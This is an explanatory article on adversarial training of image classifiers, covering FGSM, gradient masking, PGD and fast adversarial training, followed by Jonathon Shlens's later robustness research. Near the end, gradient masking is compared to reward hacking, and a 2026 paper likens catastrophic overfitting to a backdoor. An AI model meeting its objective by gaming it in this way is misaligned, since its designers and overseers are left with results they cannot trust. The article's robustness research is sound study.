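The formula printed in the 2014 paper, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − wᵀx − b)), is correct only for y = +1. For y = −1, it implies that the attack lowers the loss.

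L1 weight decay instead adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, outside the softplus. In the earlier worked example, ε‖w‖₁ was 1.6, and the attack added 0.76 to the loss at a score of 0.9. At a score of 10, it would add only about 0.0002. An L1 penalty with ε as its coefficient would add 1.6 in both cases. Adversarial training thus almost stops penalising the weights once the model is confidently right, while weight decay continues to penalise them. On examples the model gets badly wrong, the attack adds nearly the full 1.6, so adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

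Weight decay overestimates the damage from adversarial perturbations even more in deep networks and in models with many classes, because a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than ε, the error stayed above 5% even on the training set. With smaller coefficients, training succeeded but test accuracy did not improve.

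Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also argued that adversarial training is clearly useful only for models that can learn to resist adversarial examples. A linear model can't keep its output constant around each training point and also give different points different outputs. A network with a large enough hidden layer can represent such a function, though training isn't guaranteed to find it.

### Label leaking

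In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using Google's Inception v3 network. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 88.7% of images attacked with ε at 8 brightness levels, but only 76.6% of clean images.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, which is simple and predictable enough that a network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used many-step attacks or a one-step attack that moved the image towards the class the network rated least likely. They also retested the 2014 MNIST network and found that it had leaked 79 labels in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to explain its robustness. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect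 even for attacks that do not use the true label, so it may be a more general result of training on one-step examples.

Adversarial training remained a weak defence even when it avoided label leaking. A network trained with the least-likely-class attack was 73.9% accurate against that attack at ε = 16, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attack in small steps, the trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

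### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training on one-step examples can reach the same low loss with two kinds of model. In the first, no perturbation within ε raises the loss much. In the second, harmful perturbations remain, but the loss curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient no longer points to them, which is an instance of gradient masking.

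Their tests on the 2016 network pointed to the second solution. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, with ε set to 16 out of 256 brightness levels.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step against Inception v4, then transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
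| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the adversarially trained network, a random step followed by one gradient step was a more effective attack than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one. The transferred attack was also more effective than a one-step attack computed from the network's own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the small discrepancy in the 2014 MNIST results had been a possible sign of this weakness.

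To remedy this, they took some training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot affect. This reduced the error of Inception v3 under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to about 34%, but did not protect against many-step attacks made directly on the network. Gradient masking has remained a common pitfall. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a later defence with a weakness that two existing tests would have revealed, one of them a simple plot of the loss around an image.

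### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the goal of training without reference to a particular attack:

min over θ of the average of [max over η of J(θ, x + η, y)], with no entry of η larger than ε.

The inner problem is to find the most harmful perturbation for each image, and the outer problem is to choose parameters that keep the resulting loss low. FGSM solves the inner problem only for a linear approximation of the loss.

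Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. It starts at a random point within ε of the image and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + a·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where a is the step size and Π moves any input value that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value. FGSM is the special case of one step of length ε from the image itself.

PGD may not find the worst perturbation either. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but reached similar losses, with none exceptionally high. This supports their conjecture that other gradient attacks will not do much better, though an isolated point with a higher loss could still exist.

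On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8 brightness levels, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε had no robustness to PGD. At smaller ε, where the loss is often close to linear, FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable substitute.

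### The return of one-step training

PGD training is slow because every step needs another gradient. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimated that the original CIFAR-10 training code would take about 83 hours on their hardware. They returned to FGSM with one change, starting the attack from a random point within ε of the image. They combined this with standard techniques for faster training and tested the networks with 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

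| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

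Wong and colleagues' method matched earlier published results, and they called it as effective as PGD training, but PGD with the same speed-ups was still almost five points better. The zeros in the table come from a failure they named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero partway through training. Even without a random start, they kept 38.86% accuracy by checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping before the collapse.

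Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within ε of it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, because the network had learned to resist the training attack without becoming robust.

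Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to move every pixel by exactly ε, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety was not essential. A random start also shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. Random starts allowed training to work up to ε = 9/255, but it still collapsed at 10/255.

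The collapse occurred even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where one filter became an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises low alignment during training. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

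### Remedies and robustness in 2026

Researchers have since proposed many remedies that require less computation. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, including stronger random noise and step sizes that adapt during training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) cautions that many fast methods can still collapse. Researchers also have not agreed on the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger pattern instead of the image's informative features.

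Pan studied how the network's weights move during the collapse. In FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 training batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones destroyed about 70% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so minimizing that loss would do almost nothing to move the weights back.

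Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on validation images drops. None of Pan's runs with the reset collapsed, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without it did. The reset needs a training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It fails with plain FGSM training because the running average eventually drifts too.

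In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same small network (ResNet-18), the same training schedule and no extra data. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
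| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| NuAT, a one-step method with an output penalty | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark uses the checkpoint that was most robust on validation images. Pan's method reaches 50.45% under the same protocol. One-step training has caught up with PGD on this test, but both still fail on about half the images.

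The main public leaderboard, RobustBench, compares networks of different designs and sizes, and its leading entries increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. Pan and Yao argue that this makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the training method. They also warn that so much synthetic data can weaken the separation between training and test images and so inflate robustness scores.

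### The cost in clean accuracy

The 2014 claim that adversarial training also improves accuracy on clean images did not hold on larger datasets. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that it reduced clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a network overfits a small dataset and hurts when it underfits a large one. Training against stronger attacks reduced clean accuracy more. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training.

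Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found an exception in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, adds the losses on clean and adversarial images with equal weight, as the 2014 paper did, but it usually makes the adversarial images with PGD. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the two kinds of image have different statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch. AdvProp uses separate copies of these layers for adversarial images and discards them after training.

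AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered but difficult photographs, by 7 points. Larger networks gained more than small ones, which does not fit the idea that adversarial training helps only on small datasets. But Xie and colleagues aimed for accuracy rather than resistance to attack, so AdvProp does not remove the trade-off between the two. It also takes a lot of computation, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes a version designed to use less while keeping most of the benefit.

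### Influence on AI safety research

Tramèr and colleagues compared gradient masking to reward hacking, a wider problem in AI safety in which a system achieves its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The comparison fits well because the designer wants a robust network but rewards low loss on FGSM examples, which training can achieve by making FGSM ineffective.

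Research on adversarial attacks has since expanded to language models. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that this has made progress harder. For an image classifier, a fixed ε and a known label determine whether an attack has succeeded. With a language model, an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

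## Shlens's later research and remarks on reliability

Other researchers did most of the work on adversarial training after 2014. Shlens stayed at Google, where he was on the Brain team in 2019, and published mainly on the design of vision networks, image synthesis and perception for self-driving cars. He also co-wrote the 2015 report on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, with 39 others. *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning* (McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists his affiliation as Apple. He has since returned to Google, where, according to his website, he leads groups in machine learning, computer vision and basic science. In January 2026 the site listed two papers from 2025, both on computer vision.

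Only a handful of Shlens's later papers are about reliability, and most of those concern errors that nobody causes on purpose. All have several authors, so their findings, like those of 2014, are not his alone.

### Fog, noise and image frequencies

Adversarial training is meant to protect a network from attackers. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues examined how it affects a network's handling of accidental changes such as fog, blur and sensor noise. Fourier analysis treats an image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies carrying fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter those, while random noise affects all frequencies equally and so disturbs the fine detail more.

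Yin and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with fifteen kinds of corruption at five strengths. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on noisy images, one trained on adversarial examples and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
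|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| All fifteen corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on corruptions that the ordinary network had nearly always handled correctly. On images with altered brightness, for example, the error rate rose from 5% to 13%. Yin and colleagues also divided each network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averaged the ratios. By that measure, adversarial training was 8% worse than ordinary training.

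Yin and colleagues argue that training on noise or adversarial examples teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. To test this, they added noise in narrow frequency bands. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained on noise or adversarial examples, but at high frequencies it did far worse. The explanation failed in one case. Training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog should have helped against fog, but it lowered accuracy on the densest fog from 74% to 46%. They suspect that low frequencies contain too much of the useful information in a natural image for a network to learn to ignore them.

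The study also found that PGD perturbations against the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low ones. This counts against the common belief that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency patterns, which had inspired defences such as JPEG compression. Removing fine detail would still leave an attacker many usable perturbations. Networks can nevertheless make use of fine detail. One trained on ImageNet pictures with only the high frequencies left, which people can barely see, classified about half of them correctly. This fits the account of fragile but useful features by Ilyas and colleagues.

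AutoAugment did best overall, although its designers had tuned it only for clean accuracy and Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. It still made the network more sensitive to some frequencies. Yin and colleagues thought data augmentation alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

### Neighbouring video frames

*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on the small changes that occur naturally between video frames, rather than on simulated changes such as artificial fog. The videos came from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a dataset Shlens had helped to build. The researchers trained twelve network designs to sort single frames into 23 classes, once from scratch and once starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. For the frames each network classified correctly, they measured how often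 it was also right on the five frames before and the five after, a span of a third of a second in each direction.

More accurate networks were also more robust. Across the 24 networks, robustness to video changes correlated strongly with robustness to small image shifts (0.97) and to changes in colour saturation (0.96), but less with robustness to Gaussian noise (0.65). ImageNet training may explain part of this pattern, since each of the twelve networks that had it was more accurate than any of the twelve that did not.

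Hardly any of the natural errors were adversarial examples in the usual sense. Between frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel averaged 213 out of 255 brightness levels. Among pairs where the network got the first frame right and the second wrong, fewer than 0.01% stayed within ε = 16. This result partly reflects the use of the max norm. When the edge of an object moves by one pixel, a dark pixel can turn bright although the picture looks the same, so a limit on the largest change excludes many pairs that a person would call identical.

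Gu and colleagues tried several training methods, but none helped all twelve network designs. Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and its adversarial version, improved one small network by 0.8%. Weight decay improved a large network by 1.2%.

*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) criticises an earlier video evaluation, apparently this one, because nobody had checked the frames by eye. Neighbouring frames do not always look alike, and the best classifiers had lost only about 3% accuracy, so it was unclear whether there was a real problem. A new test with 3,139 sets of visually similar frames showed that the problem was real.

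### Confidence and accuracy

The maxout network of 2014 was highly confident in its wrong answers to adversarial digits. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Researchers usually measure this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

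calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |average confidence in bin k − accuracy in bin k|,

where nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k and n is the total.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that this measure is biased, most of all for perfectly calibrated models. Suppose a bin holds ten predictions, each with 80% confidence. A perfectly calibrated model will often get seven or nine of them right instead of eight. Either result adds ten percentage points of apparent error, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

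Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. Putting equal numbers of predictions in each bin reduced the bias. They also proposed choosing the number of bins automatically, adding more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Engineers use calibration measures to choose a method for correcting a model's confidence. Judged against a separate estimate of the true error, the usual measure led to the best of three correction methods for three of ten image classifiers, and the new one did so for seven.

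In a companion project, *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues trained networks to be well calibrated from the start. The usual formula for calibration error does not help in training, because a small change in confidence normally leaves a prediction in the same bin, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They made the formula smooth by letting each prediction belong partly to several bins. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, their training losses cut calibration error by 82% with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy. On corrupted images, training for calibration generally gave better estimates of uncertainty than correcting an ordinary network afterwards, though their own losses were not always the best.

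### Missing and added inputs

McKinzie and colleagues studied systems that combine several kinds of input and may lose or gain one after training, for example when a sensor fails. Shlens advised on the project and helped with the analysis and writing. The main tests used AudioSet, a collection of video clips with sound, and the researchers added the clips' titles as text. They first trained a model on unlabelled clips with all three inputs, then taught it to classify sounds from some of the inputs and tested it on others.

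The standard model's average score out of 100 was 38.1 when it received extra inputs at test time, 31.2 when some were missing and 15.1 when all were different from those in the labelled data. McKinzie and colleagues also trained the model on unlabelled clips to give the same answer from the unfamiliar inputs as from the familiar ones. They then averaged its weights with those of a version in which only the final classifier had been retrained. These steps raised the score for entirely different inputs to 26.3. Using about a hundred times as many labelled clips instead raised it only to 20.3.

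McKinzie and colleagues write that defences against adversarial examples reduce ordinary accuracy and do not carry over to more natural kinds of robustness. They cite a 2020 study by Rohan Taori and colleagues and did not test this themselves. Their claim fits the loss of clean accuracy in the Fourier study and the mixed results on video. The gains that Yin and colleagues found on noise and blur do not contradict it, since those corruptions were artificial.

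### Do adversarial images influence people?

In 2019 Zhou and Firestone reported that people are not immune to adversarial examples, which had attracted attention partly because people seemed to be. In some of their experiments, they showed people pictures that a network labels confidently but that don't look like any object, and asked them to choose a label. Even with 48 options, about 90% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance.

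Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found the agreement much weaker than it sounded. A participant who matched the network on just two of 48 pictures was counted as agreeing with it. Under that rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also have been counted as agreeing. On average, people matched the network on 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance.

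Dujmović and colleagues' own experiments suggested that people were guessing from colours and simple shapes. One picture, which a network labels "volcano", contains a glowing orange curve. The researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which could also match the curve. Agreement with the network was 28.5% with competing labels like these, barely above the 25% expected by chance, and 49.8% with random alternatives. For pictures resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance. The researchers accepted that an earlier study, which flashed perturbed photographs for about 70 milliseconds, had found a real effect, but stressed how small it was.

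Shlens and Goodfellow, with nine others, wrote *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which returned to ordinary photographs with small perturbations. In the opening experiment, 38 people briefly saw a photograph, then a high-contrast pattern that cut short their view of it, and chose between two classes, such as dog and cat. The researchers had perturbed a dog photograph, for example, so that a group of networks would label it a cat, with ε at 32 of 256 brightness levels.

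Any perturbation of that size might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control, Veerabadran and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version changes pixels by the same amounts, but its pattern no longer lines up with the image, which largely removes its effect on networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval).

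This result could arise simply because the upright perturbation covers the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped one covers other parts. When 50 other people did the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, their error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the effect may come from obscured detail.

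They therefore ran three more experiments with smaller perturbations, from ε = 2 to ε = 16. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

| Pair of images | Participants | Lean towards the networks' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards and away from the photograph's own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
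| Perturbed towards another class, and the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far choices exceeded the 50% expected by chance. This excess grew with ε but was detectable even at ε = 2.

Each design has a weakness. A perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like might simply sharpen the picture. Flipping a perturbation keeps its size but changes how visible it is. In a separate test, people found the unflipped images more distorted, although Veerabadran and colleagues found that distortion did not explain the choices. The comparison of two wrong classes is the most convincing, because people gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on the question. If one version had merely looked sharper or more damaged, people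 should have favoured it whichever class they were asked about. But the question can be odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

These experiments avoid much of the 2020 criticism. They measure average choices instead of counting participants who beat chance, and since both images come from one photograph, its obvious colours and shapes cannot determine the answer. But the effect is still small. With two wrong classes and ε = 2, people chose the answer the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images.

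Veerabadran and colleagues also studied what people and networks have in common. They made perturbations with a convolutional network, which applies small local filters across the image, and with a self-attention network, which can relate any part of the image to any other. Both kinds influenced people's choices, which followed the perturbation 51.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 52.5% for the self-attention network. The difference was not statistically significant. When 396 people compared the two kinds directly at ε = 16, they clearly preferred the self-attention images as examples of the target class. The self-attention perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely.

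The convolutional design loosely resembles the visual cortex and the self-attention design does not, so Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that similar anatomy cannot be the main reason people and networks agree. They attribute the agreement to a shared sensitivity to statistical patterns in natural images that are more complex than brightness or contrast. This is a plausible inference by elimination, but the experiments did not vary those patterns. The strength of an image's effect on people also correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.29) with the strength of its effect on a separate network.

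### Public remarks

Outside his papers, Shlens has said little in public about the reliability of machine learning. In May 2018 he gave a seminar at MIT on how networks learn to represent images. According to the abstract published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he planned to discuss automatically designed networks and the synthesis of painting styles, and hoped to "highlight common threads in machine and human vision". The abstract does not mention adversarial examples or safety.

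General web and news searches for Shlens's name turn up no stated view on AI alignment, the risks of advanced AI or its governance. The closest thing in his published work is a passage in the 2023 study of human observers, which gives the shared view of its eleven authors. Veerabadran and colleagues worried that someone could use networks to alter images automatically and on a large scale, so that even a weak effect on each viewer might shift a population's choices. They had shown only that a perturbation can make a picture look slightly more like a cat or a bottle, and they wrote that it was an open question whether one could make a politician look more trustworthy. They cited the risk as a reason for continued research on AI safety and security.
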